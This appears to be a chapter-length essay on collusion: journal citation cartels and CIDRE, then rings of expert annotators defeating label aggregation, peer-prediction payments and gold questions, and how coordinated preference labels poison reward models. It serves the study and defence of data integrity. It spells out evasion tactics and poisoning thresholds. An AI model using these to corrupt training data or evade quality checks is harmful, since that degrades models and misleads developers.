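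Retraction Watch (2025) asked the publishers to explain. Sami Sajjadifar, who heads the company that publishes *Chemical Methodologies*, attributed the citations to "genuine scientific overlap" and denied any ties to the other journal. Wiley, the donor's publisher, appealed and said an internal investigation had found no integrity problems. A reader, Alexander Magazinov, posted a letter from a year earlier in which the donor journal was asked how one person had received at least 809 citations from six of its articles. If Magazinov's count is right, the main beneficiary may have been an individual, and the recipient journal may have gained by accident, but the percentages Clarivate publishes cannot show whether this happened.

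Clarivate reports an anomaly without deciding whether anyone cheated, and lets publishers appeal if they have supporting data. This seems a sensible way to treat a score that may be false, because the score is misleading even if nobody cheated. But it hurts honest authors who published in the journal. A vendor that suspended an annotator's rating on similar evidence would have to make sure the annotator didn't lose pay during the investigation.

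Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) covers 22,643 journals, and Clarivate suppressed only eight of them. Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, called citations a "currency" in an interview with 张 (2026), *南迪塔·夸德里：科研评价改革，需警惕不正当激励*, and said that highly cited work is no longer necessarily high quality.

The fall from 20 to eight is weak evidence that manipulation has declined. Clarivate suppressed 20 journals in 2018, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) reported, and 33 in 2020, when it changed its test for self-citation. It suppressed three in 2022, four in 2023 and 17 in 2024. Retraction Watch (2024) attributes part of the 2024 increase to the addition of 7,200 journals to the rankings. Cartels may also have learned to stay below the thresholds.

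### How CIDRE searches for groups

A test that compares two journals at a time can miss a larger cartel. Suppose five journals each receive 8 percent of their citations from each of the other four. No pair looks extreme, but every journal gets 32 percent of its citations from the group.

Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, designed an algorithm called CIDRE (for "citation donors and recipients") to find such groups. They applied it to 48,821 journals, counting only the citations that affect impact factors.

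CIDRE first estimates how often each journal would cite each other journal under normal conditions. A statistical model sorts the journals into blocks, which roughly correspond to research fields, according to their citations over 20 years. The expected number of citations from journal *i* to journal *j* in a given year is then

*λ*ᵢⱼ = *C* × *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ

where *C* is the number of citations from *i*'s block to *j*'s block, *a*ᵢ is *i*'s share of all the citations its block gives, and *b*ⱼ is *j*'s share of all the citations its block receives. If a block cites itself 10,000 times, *i* gives 2 percent of its citations and *j* receives 3 percent, the expected number is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 6.

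The algorithm then tests whether the number of citations is too high to be due to chance, assuming that citations vary around *λ* according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If six citations are expected, eight would be unremarkable, but 60 would be practically impossible by chance. Because it tests a huge number of journal pairs, CIDRE corrects for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Richardson and colleagues also used on PLOS ONE's editors. It also requires that more than half of *i*'s citations to *j* fall in the two years that count. If a pair passes both tests, CIDRE treats all the citations from *i* to *j* as excessive, including the six expected by chance.

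The last stage looks for journals that exchange these excessive citations. For a group *U*, each journal gets two scores:

donor score = excessive citations it gives to others in *U* ÷ all citations it gives

recipient score = excessive citations it receives from others in *U* ÷ all citations it receives

At the start, *U* contains every journal. CIDRE removes journals whose donor and recipient scores are both below 0.15, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats this until every remaining journal has at least one score of 0.15 or higher. Removing one journal can lower another's score. For example, a journal that receives 10 percent of its citations from A and 8 percent from B, all of them excessive, has a recipient score of 0.18 and stays in *U*. If CIDRE removes A, the score falls to 0.08, and CIDRE removes this journal too unless its donor score is at least 0.15. After the last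 removal, CIDRE splits the remaining journals into groups linked by excessive citations and discards any group with 50 or fewer citations between its members.

CIDRE found 184 groups in the data for 2010 to 2019, with an average of four journals each. Kojaku and colleagues compared them with 22 groups that Journal Citation Reports had suspended for stacking. CIDRE detected 12 of the 22, including 10 before the year of their suspension and one during that year. It detected seven for several years before they were suspended. Three standard algorithms for finding clusters in networks detected none of the 22, because they mostly find research fields.

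This is a good result, though the comparison favours CIDRE somewhat. Kojaku and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.15 because every recipient that Journal Citation Reports had suspended got at least 15 percent of its citations from donors. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the other groups were innocent.

CIDRE missed some groups because of gaps in the data. In one case the citations came from two papers that had dropped out of the database after being retracted, and CIDRE found the group once the researchers restored the papers. An annotation vendor could create a similar gap by deleting all record of a banned annotator's work. It should keep the labels out of training but preserve them as evidence, because they may be the only link to the annotator's partners.

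### A warning that took six years to act on

CIDRE also flagged three surgery journals in the data for 2019, a year for which Journal Citation Reports had reported no stacking. *Annals of Medicine and Surgery* and *International Journal of Surgery Case Reports* required authors to cite a guideline on writing case reports, published in the *International Journal of Surgery*. The two journals cited it 483 times in 2019. Without those citations, the *International Journal of Surgery*'s impact factor would have been 20 percent lower. The guideline's author was an editor of that journal and of one of the two citing it, and 79 people sat on both journals' editorial boards. The guideline had replaced an earlier version just as that version became too old to count toward the impact factor.

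Kojaku and colleagues published these details in 2020. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon's publishing empire* (March 2026) reported that mandatory citations had inflated the impact factor of the *International Journal of Surgery*, which the surgeon Riaz Agha founded. The journalists had correspondence in which Agha told an author to cite one of his papers. A week later, Clarivate stopped adding new articles from a group of surgery journals to Web of Science (Retraction Watch, *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*). The publisher, Wolters Kluwer, then dropped some of the citation requirements (Retraction Watch, April 2026).

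The algorithm had found the pattern years earlier, but nobody with the power to act was required to investigate. A vendor that runs such a test should decide beforehand who must investigate a flagged group, and how soon.

### When honest specialists look like a cartel

Journals in small specialities cite each other heavily for good reasons, which is the main difficulty for any test of this kind. CIDRE flagged a group of crystallography journals in 2017 because two of them had cited a single paper in a third 594 times. The paper describes software that crystallographers commonly use, and the two journals required anyone who used the software to cite the paper. The citation pattern is almost the same as in the surgery case, but the surgery guideline's author was an editor of the journal that benefited, which citation counts do not record.

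A literature journal, *Keats-Shelley Journal*, appeared in another group because it published an annual bibliography. One edition had 42 pages, 40 of them references. Without its citations, the impact factors of seven other journals would have been at least 57 percent lower. There is no sign of a deal, and the effect was so large only because articles on Romantic poetry receive few citations.

Such cases may be common. CIDRE flagged 159 groups that Journal Citation Reports had never suspended. In 93 of them, a single paper or a single author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group. The cause could be one person deliberately inflating citation counts, or one long review article. Kojaku and colleagues therefore want experts to examine the groups, and do not treat CIDRE's results as proof of misconduct.

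Whether citations look excessive depends largely on how finely the model divides the journals into blocks. If it puts four journals on a rare mineral into a large block for geology, the expected number of citations between them is no higher than for other geology journals of the same size, so their honest citations will look excessive. If the blocks are too small, the model can hide a real cartel. In the extreme case where the donor and the recipient each have a block to themselves, *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are both 1 and *C* is the number of citations between them, so the expected number equals the actual number and there is never any excess.

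Evidence from outside the baseline can help separate the two explanations. CIDRE flagged two mathematics journals with the same chief editor. Of the 126 authors whose papers in one journal cited the other, 107 had never cited it before. A shared speciality does not easily explain why so many people began citing a journal at the same time, but Kojaku and colleagues do not report that the editor asked for the citations.

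Another approach is to ask whether someone could have done the same honest work without raising the score. Davis (2016) applied this to a paper that had formally cited every article in the dataset it analysed. The paper could have described the dataset, listed the articles in an appendix, or used older articles that did not count towards the score. These alternatives do not prove intent, but the editors of the journal that lost its impact factor apologised and agreed to use an appendix in future.

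### Scores and baselines in annotation

Vendors also score annotators by their peers' endorsements, such as a checker's approvals or agreement with colleagues. Suppose an annotator completes 40 tasks and honest checkers would approve 70 percent of them. If a friend checks 10 of the tasks and approves them all, the expected approval rate rises to 31 out of 40, or about 78 percent. That increase could keep the annotator from being dropped from the project.

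The damage is smaller than in publishing because each task has a fixed number of checks. The friend can add only ten approvals, whereas one review gave *Cell Transplantation* 445 citations. A vendor can also recalculate the annotator's rate leaving out each checker in turn, much as Clarivate recalculates rankings without self-citations. Without the friend, the rate would fall back to about 70 percent. This test is less reliable in a pool of six, because leaving out any one checker removes about a fifth of the evidence.

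A test for suspicious pairs needs a separate baseline for each speciality. If checkers are assigned at random among six chemists, each colleague should check 20 percent of a chemist's work, so a 15 percent threshold like CIDRE's would flag every pair. In a pool of 200, the expected share is 0.5 percent, and 20 percent would be alarming. A vendor whose software assigns checkers at random knows the expected share exactly, while anyone studying citations has to estimate it from past behaviour.

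The vendor has no such advantage with approval rates. Two spectroscopists who trained together may honestly approve nearly all of each other's work, which would look suspicious next to the average for all of chemistry. Comparing them only with other spectroscopists is fairer, but a ring can distort that baseline. If checks are assigned at random, three colluders in a pool of six do two-fifths of the checks on one another's work. If everyone does the same number of tasks, those checks make up a fifth of all checks in the pool, enough for the colluders' approvals to raise the rate that the vendor takes to be normal. The vendor could instead take its baseline from outside specialists, if it paid for enough of their checks to get a reliable rate.

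## When agreement is taken as proof of quality: combining labels, rating experts and paying them

Outside specialists are expensive, so a vendor will want to learn as much as it can from its annotators' labels. When several people label the same item, the vendor can combine their labels, rate each person by how often they agree with the result, and base their pay on that rating. This treats agreement as a sign of quality. That is reasonable for honest experts, because people who work separately are more likely to agree on the right answer than to make the same mistake, but colluding annotators can agree on any answer they choose.

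### What two colluders do to a majority vote

Suppose five experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

If two of the five experts collude and give the same wrong answer, the developer still sees five labels, but the majority is right only if all three honest experts are right. The probability of that is 0.8³, or 51 percent.

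Two careless annotators who guessed separately would do much less harm. The majority would still be right 82 percent of the time, because the two guesses would often cancel out. A lazy ring, in which one member answers honestly and the other copies, would do even less harm. The majority would be right 90 percent of the time, and a developer would probably never notice the drop from 94 percent.

The 94 percent figure depends on the experts' errors being independent given the truth. This means that once we know the right answer, learning that one expert got it wrong doesn't change how likely it is that another did. Colluding experts break this assumption deliberately, but honest experts can also break it, for example when a question is misleading or when they had the same teacher.

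### How copying earns a high rating

A majority vote also gives a weak expert as much influence as a strong one. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, tries to correct this by estimating each annotator's error rates and the true labels together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls it one of the most influential models in the field.

The model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability that the annotator will choose each available label for each possible true label. A chemist's table might show that they approve 95 percent of sound solutions but also 30 percent of flawed ones. The vendor could work out the most likely true label for each item from the tables, or the tables from the true labels, but it knows neither. The usual method therefore starts with a guess at the labels, often the majority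 vote, and estimates the tables from that. It then uses the tables to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

In the simplest version, each annotator has a single probability *p* of being right on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally common. The annotator's vote then has a weight of

log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, someone who is right 80 percent of the time has a weight of 1.4, and someone who is right 95 percent of the time has 2.9. Two people rated at 95 percent can therefore outvote three rated at 80 percent. This is sensible if the ratings are accurate, but the method rates annotators by how often they agree with labels they helped to determine.

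In the lazy ring example, all five people submit answers that are right 80 percent of the time, but two of them always submit the same answer. Those two are in the majority whenever at least one honest expert agrees with them. They therefore match the majority on 89 percent of items, while each honest expert matches it on only 79 percent. From these figures, the method gives the pair a combined weight of 4.2 and the three honest experts a combined weight of 4.0. The pair now outvotes the honest experts even when all three disagree with it, so in the next round the method takes the pair's answer as the truth on every item, and the ratings move further apart.

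| | Actually right | Matches the majority | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of the pair | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| Each honest expert | 80% | 79% | 68% |

This calculation assumes that the method settles on one label per item in each round. The full method keeps probabilities instead, but in this example it reaches the same result after a few more rounds. The final labels are right only 80 percent of the time, which is no more accurate than one person's labels, although the developer paid five people. A simple majority vote would have been right 90 percent of the time. The pair can also now make any false answer the final label by submitting it.

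Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) found the same weakness in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, which simulated 60 annotators labelling 5,000 items with three possible answers. Some of them colluded, giving the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the number of colluders rose, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene quickly fell to 50 percent, while that of majority vote declined more slowly. The colluders' correct answers probably helped them by raising the model's estimates of their reliability.

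Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, added simulated bad annotators to four real datasets. Dawid-Skene and GLAD, a related method that also estimates each item's difficulty, worked well when the added annotators answered at random. Both methods lost accuracy sharply on all four datasets when the added annotators gave the same answer as each other. Tests with random spammers are therefore a poor guide to whether a method can resist collusion.

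Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by giving less weight to people who answer many items. This correction suited their simulated colluders, who answered every item, but it would miss a ring whose members do an ordinary amount of work. The busiest expert annotator may also be the best, and without true labels a vendor can't tell in advance whether the correction will help.

A small pool can also supply too few labels to estimate all the numbers in the tables. For grades from one to five, each annotator's table has 25 entries, so six chemists have 150 between them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the number of labels has to be at least of the same order as the number of entries. If each item has only one label, as in Ren and colleagues' study of shortcuts in science answers, there is no agreement to measure.

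### What a buyer's own ratings can achieve

If colluders form a majority, no method can identify the truth from the labels alone. Suppose three chemists consistently favour one set of solutions and three others favour another. The labels show that there are two camps, but not which one is honest. Someone outside both camps has to judge some of the solutions.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that surprisingly few outside judgements can be enough to select good items, even if most annotators are dishonest. In their model, many annotators rate the quality of many items from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants to select the best ones. Only a fraction *α* of the annotators are reliable. The rest may submit any ratings they like, and may plan them together with full knowledge of how the reliable annotators behave.

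The buyer assigns items to annotators at random. Any two annotators will probably have rated few items in common, so an algorithm uses the overall pattern of ratings to infer which items each annotator would put at the top. The reliable annotators should have similar lists, so they form a large group. If a fraction *α* of the annotators are reliable, there can be at most 1/*α* separate groups of that size, or four if *α* is a quarter. The buyer then rates a few random items and relies on the annotators whose lists best fit those ratings. Each list has a fixed length, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving top marks to half the items.

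The guarantee has several conditions:

- Reliable annotators must make independent errors.
- They must broadly agree with the buyer about which items are better, though some may be harsher than others.
- The buyer's own ratings may be imprecise, but they must be right on average and independent of the other ratings.

Let *β* be the fraction of items that the buyer wants to keep, and *ε* the acceptable loss in average quality compared with a perfect selection. With *n* annotators and *m* items, where *m* is at least *n*, the method succeeds with 99 percent probability if

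ratings per annotator ≥ *C*₁ × (*m*/*n*)/(*βα*³*ε*⁴)

ratings by the buyer ≥ *C*₂ × log(1/(*αβε*))/(*βε*²)

The theorem does not give values for the constants *C*₁ and *C*₂. If a project doubles both its annotators and its items, neither requirement rises. This is very useful for a company with 100,000 annotators, because a buyer could check a few hundred items and use the results to select from a huge dataset.

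It is much less useful for six chemists. Suppose four of them are reliable, the buyer wants the better half of the items, and the acceptable loss is 0.1. If both constants are 1, the buyer must rate about 680 items, and each chemist must rate 67,500 × *m*/*n*. No chemist can rate more than all *m* items, so the condition can hold only with at least 67,500 chemists, however many items there are. Even with an acceptable loss of 0.5, half of the quality scale, the pool would need 108 people.

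These figures only indicate the scale, because the real constants could be larger or smaller. Steinhardt and colleagues also say they probably require more ratings from each annotator than necessary. The method might still work in a small pool, but the theorem is no reason for a vendor to expect that. If a project has only 100 chemistry items, a buyer who can afford hundreds of trusted ratings would do better to check every item.

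The buyer's ratings remain useful in a small pool even without the guarantee. If two groups of chemists disagree, a trusted specialist can judge some of the disputed items. The specialist should also judge some undisputed ones, because a ring that supplied every label for an item leaves no disagreement. Steinhardt and colleagues have the buyer rate items after everyone else has finished, so that colluders can't adapt their answers to the buyer's ratings.

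### Separating colluders before combining labels

A vendor can also try to identify suspicious annotators before combining the labels. The method of Traganitis and Giannakis starts by counting how often each pair of annotators agrees. If two honest annotators make independent errors, their individual error rates determine how often they should agree. Colluders agree with each other more often than their error rates would predict. The algorithm uses this difference to sort annotators into two groups.

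The algorithm then needs more information to tell which group is honest. The vendor can assume that most annotators are honest or name one person it trusts. One trusted person can be enough even when colluders are in the majority, if the algorithm has sorted everyone correctly. The method combines the suspicious group's labels into a single vote and counts it alongside the honest group's individual votes. This is a good compromise because a group of innocent specialists mistaken for colluders would still have some influence.

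The method performed well in most of the simulations and on six real datasets with added colluders, but the smallest of those datasets had 39 annotators. The theory requires more than *K*² honest annotators, where *K* is the number of possible labels, so a yes-or-no question needs at least five and a five-point scale needs at least 26. If two of six chemists collude, only four honest ones are left, which is too few even for a yes-or-no question.

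Careful colluders can also avoid detection. In one set of simulations, the colluders made ordinary, independent mistakes on the items they did not want to corrupt. When they corrupted only a small share of the items, the algorithm put everyone in one group and missed them. A ring working for an employer or a cause would probably behave this way.

Another approach limits colluders' influence without identifying them. Sports competitions often drop the judges' highest and lowest scores and average the rest. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) analyse this kind of rule for experts who each give one of two reports, when at most *k* of them collude. They prove that dropping the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averaging the others minimises the worst-case loss, measured as the absolute error compared with an ideal aggregator, as long as the share of colluders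 stays below a certain limit.

"Best possible" may still not be very good. With five reports and two colluders, the rule drops four and keeps the middle one. For a yes-or-no question, the middle report is always the majority answer, so the rule would not improve the 51 percent in the first example.

Trimming helps more with scores, although the proof does not cover them. Suppose three honest experts give a rubric item weights of 4, 5 and 6, and two colluders both give it 10. The plain average is 7. Dropping the two highest and two lowest weights leaves 6, which is above the honest average of 5 but within the range the honest experts gave. However, the vendor has to guess how many experts are colluding. If it drops only one weight from each end, the average stays at 7. Guo and Kong also show that a small group of colluders can do serious damage when experts can give a wider range of reports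 and have more varied information.

### Paying people to agree

Payment can encourage honest work from the start. The simplest scheme is output agreement, which pays two people when they give the same answer. The ESP game, released online in 2004, used it to label images. Two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word. Since they could not talk to each other, their best strategy was usually to describe the picture.

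Two checkers who can talk have the easier strategy of approving everything. They always agree and get paid, and they never have to read the work. Even checkers who have never spoken might arrive at this strategy, since approval is an obvious choice.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for this kind of blind agreement. Their rule is an example of peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. It compares two people's agreement on a shared task with how often they would agree by chance, given their answers on other tasks. For a choice between approval and rejection, the reward is

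*R* = *A* − *B*, where *B* = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

*A* is 1 if the two agree on the shared task and 0 if they don't. *x* is the share of other tasks that the first person approved, and *y* is the same share for the second person. The vendor calculates *x* and *y* from different tasks so that a real similarity between the tasks does not affect the result.

If both checkers approve everything, *A* and *B* are both 1 and the reward is zero. If they toss coins, they agree half the time, the rate expected by chance, and again earn zero on average. Suppose instead that half the work deserves approval and both checkers honestly judge it with 80 percent accuracy. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of cases. The rate expected by chance is 50 percent, so they earn 0.18 per task on average. The vendor multiplies this reward by a sum of money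 large enough to make the effort worthwhile.

A practical weakness is that the reward shrinks when nearly all the work is good. If 95 percent of it deserves approval, the same two checkers earn only 0.03 per task. To give them the same incentive, the vendor would have to scale up the reward about five times as much, and random variation would make their pay much less predictable.

The rule also needs changing for graded scales. If one expert gives an essay 2 out of 5, a second is more likely than usual to give it a 1, a 2 or a 3. Two graders can therefore earn more by agreeing to report a 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. The condition that prevents this trick held for only about a third of the questions with three possible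 grades, and for none of those with four or five.

Their solution, called correlated agreement, counts two different grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance predicts. For grades *i* and *j*, the rule calculates

*Δ*ᵢⱼ = P(*i* and *j* together) − P(*i*) × P(*j*)

and treats them as matching if *Δ*ᵢⱼ is positive. A 1 and a 2 may then already count as a match, so the graders gain nothing by changing their reports. No strategy earns more than honest reporting on average, and any strategy that ignores the work earns zero. Like the original rule, this assumes that the graders have no other way to coordinate their answers.

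Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, takes a different approach. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. More precisely, its score is

log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

If 30 percent of chemists reject a solution when the group's average prediction was 10 percent, a rejection earns a score of log 3. The scoring assumes that people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Those who don't hold an opinion therefore underestimate how common it is, so an honest answer tends to be more popular than the group expects. A separate score for accurate predictions discourages people from making false ones.

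This method suits a large survey better than a small pool. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee requires the number of people answering each question to grow without limit. Two colluders among six chemists supply a third of the answers and can make almost any answer surprisingly common. A later version works with small groups, but it gives the highest possible reward for giving the same answer every time.

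### Answers keyed to task numbers

The rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh defeats checkers who always give the same answer, but colluders can instead use a pattern. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, give an example in which everyone has the same numbered tasks. Translated to checking, the colluders approve every even-numbered task and reject every odd-numbered one. They always agree, so *A* is 1. Each approves half the tasks, so chance predicts

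*B* = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

The colluders earn 0.5 per task without reading any of the work. That is the most anyone can earn when both people approve equally often, and almost three times the 0.18 that the honest checkers earned.

A vendor can break this pattern by giving each checker a different random set of tasks in a shuffled order, and hiding any number that two checkers could compare. One checker's fourth task may then be another's eleventh. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, with a random order, a strategy that varies from task to task earns the same on average as a single mixed strategy used for every task. For the odd-and-even pattern, that mixed strategy is a coin toss, which earns zero. Checkers must also not know which tasks they share or which ones the vendor will use to calculate *B*.

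These precautions cost very little, and a vendor that pays for agreement should use all of them. But they can't hide the task itself. Two physicists who see the same problem could agree to approve it if its first sentence has an even number of words. Their answers would again match perfectly, whatever number the vendor had given the task. They could also send each other a photograph of the problem. Dasgupta and Ghosh explicitly assume that checkers don't know who else is judging a task and therefore don't collude, which is hard to defend in a pool of six.

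The rule would also reward two checkers who never communicate but paste each task into the same chatbot, even when the chatbot gives them both the same wrong answer.

Colluders can also manipulate the size of the reward. If a vendor raises its bonuses until people work carefully, colluders can work carelessly until the bonus goes up. Liu and Chen reduce this incentive by dividing annotators at random into two groups and basing each group's bonus on how the other group behaves. Annotators then can't directly raise their own bonus by working carelessly, but two friends in different groups can each do so to raise the other's. If six annotators are split into two groups of three, any two friends among them have a 60 percent chance of being placed in different groups.

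*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains that if everyone can collude and share the money, no payment rule can make honesty the most profitable choice. The ring can use its total earnings to compensate any member who would earn more by leaving. Friends or relatives may share money this way without thinking of it as a bribe. Payment rules also have little effect on a ring that wants to promote a product or damage a model, because they are designed on the assumption that people care only about what they earn.

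The evidence on how people respond to peer prediction is mixed. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants answered truthfully more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty could pay well. Shnayder and colleagues cite another experiment in which coordinated, uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem, perhaps because there were many possible answers to coordinate on. Neither experiment involved experts who already knew each other, so a vendor should be cautious about relying on either.

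### Paying for agreement with someone trusted

A vendor can avoid much of this by comparing an annotator's answers with a trusted specialist's. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analyse a simple rule under which the vendor checks each answer with some probability, pays for a checked answer only if it matches the specialist's, and pays in full for any unchecked answer. They prove that this rule gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction rules while requiring fewer trusted evaluations. Because annotators' pay no longer depends on their colleagues' answers, they also have no financial reason to match one another.

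The necessary number of checks depends on what an annotator stands to lose. Suppose that approving work unread saves effort worth *c*, that a careful answer is more likely to match the specialist's by a probability of *d*, and that a mismatch costs the annotator *w*. Careful work pays if the vendor checks at least a fraction *q* of the answers, where

*q* = *c*/(*dw*)

If *c* is $15, *d* is 0.4 and only the $85 for that task is at stake, the vendor has to check 44 percent of the answers. If a mismatch costs the annotator a contract worth $3,400, the vendor has to check only about 1 percent. But ending a contract over a single mismatch would be unfair, because honest experts will sometimes disagree with the specialist too. A loss between $85 and $3,400, after several mismatches, seems more reasonable.

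Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. That objection is fair for a project with millions of cheap ratings, but weaker for one with a few hundred expert tasks, where each false label matters more and the vendor already pays highly for every answer. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, also found in simulations that occasional help from a costly trusted source reduced the damage from collusion. They note that if all the annotators collude, a vendor can't reliably detect it without some true answers. An agreement-based method would rate them all as perfectly accurate.

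### What gold questions catch

Gold questions, whose answers the vendor already knows, are the most familiar way to check labels against something other than annotators' agreement. A ring can't change the correct answer by agreeing on another, but gold questions are scarce in expert work, so the ring can still lie on many other questions.

Suppose an annotator has 10 gold questions among their tasks, and their ring submits false answers on 5 percent of tasks at random. The chance that none of the false answers falls on a gold question is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, the vendor would need to give that annotator 59 gold questions. In research-level chemistry, writing that many could cost more than the project.

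Members of a ring can improve their chances of escaping detection by comparing the tasks they were given. If real tasks go to only one annotator each, any task that two members have both seen is probably a gold question. Suppose the vendor has 40 gold questions and gives each annotator 10 of them at random. In a ring of four, each member will recognise nearly six of their 10 on average. If they answer those correctly and continue to lie on 5 percent of the other tasks, their chance of escaping detection rises to about 81 percent. If the vendor has only 10 gold questions and gives them to everyone, the ring can recognise all of them. With 400, the chance of escape falls back to about 62 percent, but the vendor has to write ten times as many questions.

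The vendor could also send some real tasks to several people, so that members who receive the same task can't assume it is a gold question. This would cost more per item but provide extra labels to compare. Replacing gold questions regularly also helps, especially if members pass them on to friends who join later.

Even an unrecognised gold question may not reveal a lie, because honest experts also make mistakes. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time answers all 10 questions correctly only 11 percent of the time, so the vendor can't require a perfect score. If the pass mark is seven out of 10, this expert passes 88 percent of the time. An equally able expert who deliberately gives wrong answers on 5 percent of tasks is right 76 percent of the time and still passes 80 percent of the time. The test can remove people who don't know the subject, but it does little to distinguish honest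 experts from dishonest ones.

These figures also depend on the ring lying at random. Annotators who only want to favour one company's drug can answer every general chemistry question honestly. To catch them, the vendor needs gold questions on the subjects where someone has a motive to lie. But many questions on those subjects, such as which of two treatments an answer should recommend first, are matters of judgement.

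For such tasks, it is better to have a trusted specialist judge a random sample of the finished work. The ring can't recognise the checks, because the vendor chooses them only after everyone has submitted their answers. The specialist can also judge whether a wrong answer looks like a reasonable mistake, which an answer key doesn't show. The vendor still needs to check 59 tasks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one lie if 5 percent of the answers are lies. But it can concentrate the checks on sensitive subjects, and it doesn't have to write any new questions.

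## How a few coordinated labels can change a trained model

False labels that the checkers miss and aggregation doesn't remove are used to train the model. Their effect depends more on the ring's share of the labels about one subject than on its share of the whole dataset.

### From preference labels to scores

The standard way to fit a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that an annotator's choice between two responses depends on the gap between their scores:

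P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

With equal scores, each response has a 50 percent chance. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives A 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If many people label the same pair, the best fit is

*s*(A) − *s*(B) = log(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

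Suppose 70 percent of honest labels favour A. The fitted gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in A's favour. If a ring then supplies 30 percent of all the labels and always picks B, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the labels favour A, and the gap becomes log(0.49/0.51), or −0.04. A gap that small would push the next model only weakly toward B. But the ring has cancelled out the honest majority's preference for A, and a system that picks the highest-scoring response will now pick B.

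The share of labels a ring needs to cancel the honest experts' preference depends on how strongly those experts agree. If 55 percent of honest labels favor one answer, the ring needs 9 percent of all labels. It needs 29 percent if 70 percent favor that answer, and 47 percent if 95 percent do. Each false label therefore has the most effect on close calls, where it also looks most like an honest opinion.

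*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found the same thing in real reward models by swapping 30 percent of the labels in a public preference dataset. The models kept most of what they had learned after swapping the labels on the pairs with the clearest winners, but lost nearly all of it after swapping those on the closest pairs.

Close calls are common even among honest annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no settled view and make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Their remedy could backfire if some annotators collude, because people who have agreed on their answers can easily be consistent. If two of ten annotators collude and the developer drops three honest but inconsistent ones, the colluders' share rises from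 20 to 29 percent, just enough to force a tie when honest annotators prefer the other answer 70 percent of the time.

### Why a small speciality is easier to move

Most pairs get only one label, so a reward model has to learn from features that many pairs share. A and B are therefore better thought of as kinds of response, such as answers that recommend an established drug first and answers that recommend a new one. How much a few coordinated labels can change the model depends mainly on how many honest labels are relevant to that choice.

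If 1,000 honest labels compare an established drug with an alternative, and 700 favour the established drug, a ring has to add more than 400 labels to reverse the ranking. If there are only ten honest labels, and seven favour the established drug, five more are enough. Labels about politeness or refusing dangerous requests come from annotators in every subject, so two colluders will hardly affect them. But two colluders among six chemists supply a third of the chemistry labels. If they always pick answer B while the other four pick answer A 70 percent of the time, the log-odds of A over B are −0.13, so B ranks higher.

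Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the annotator's preferred response higher. Suppose a reward model is 75 percent accurate and half a percent of the test comparisons are about chemistry. If it got all of those wrong, its overall accuracy would fall only to about 74.6 percent. A separate score for chemistry would show the damage, unless the test labels came from the same pool of annotators. In the first example, 51 percent of all labels favour B, so on test labels from that pool, a reward model that had learned the ring's preference would score slightly higher than one that had not.

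A small drop in accuracy can also hide much broader damage. When Wu swapped 10 percent of the labels at random, the accuracy of the smaller of his two reward models fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although its ranking reversed on 11 percent of pairs. Some of those rankings would probably have changed between any two training runs. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, and swapping 33 percent halved the larger model's. With half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, yet the chosen response's score still rose as the number of options grew, so a developer watching that score would have thought the method was working.

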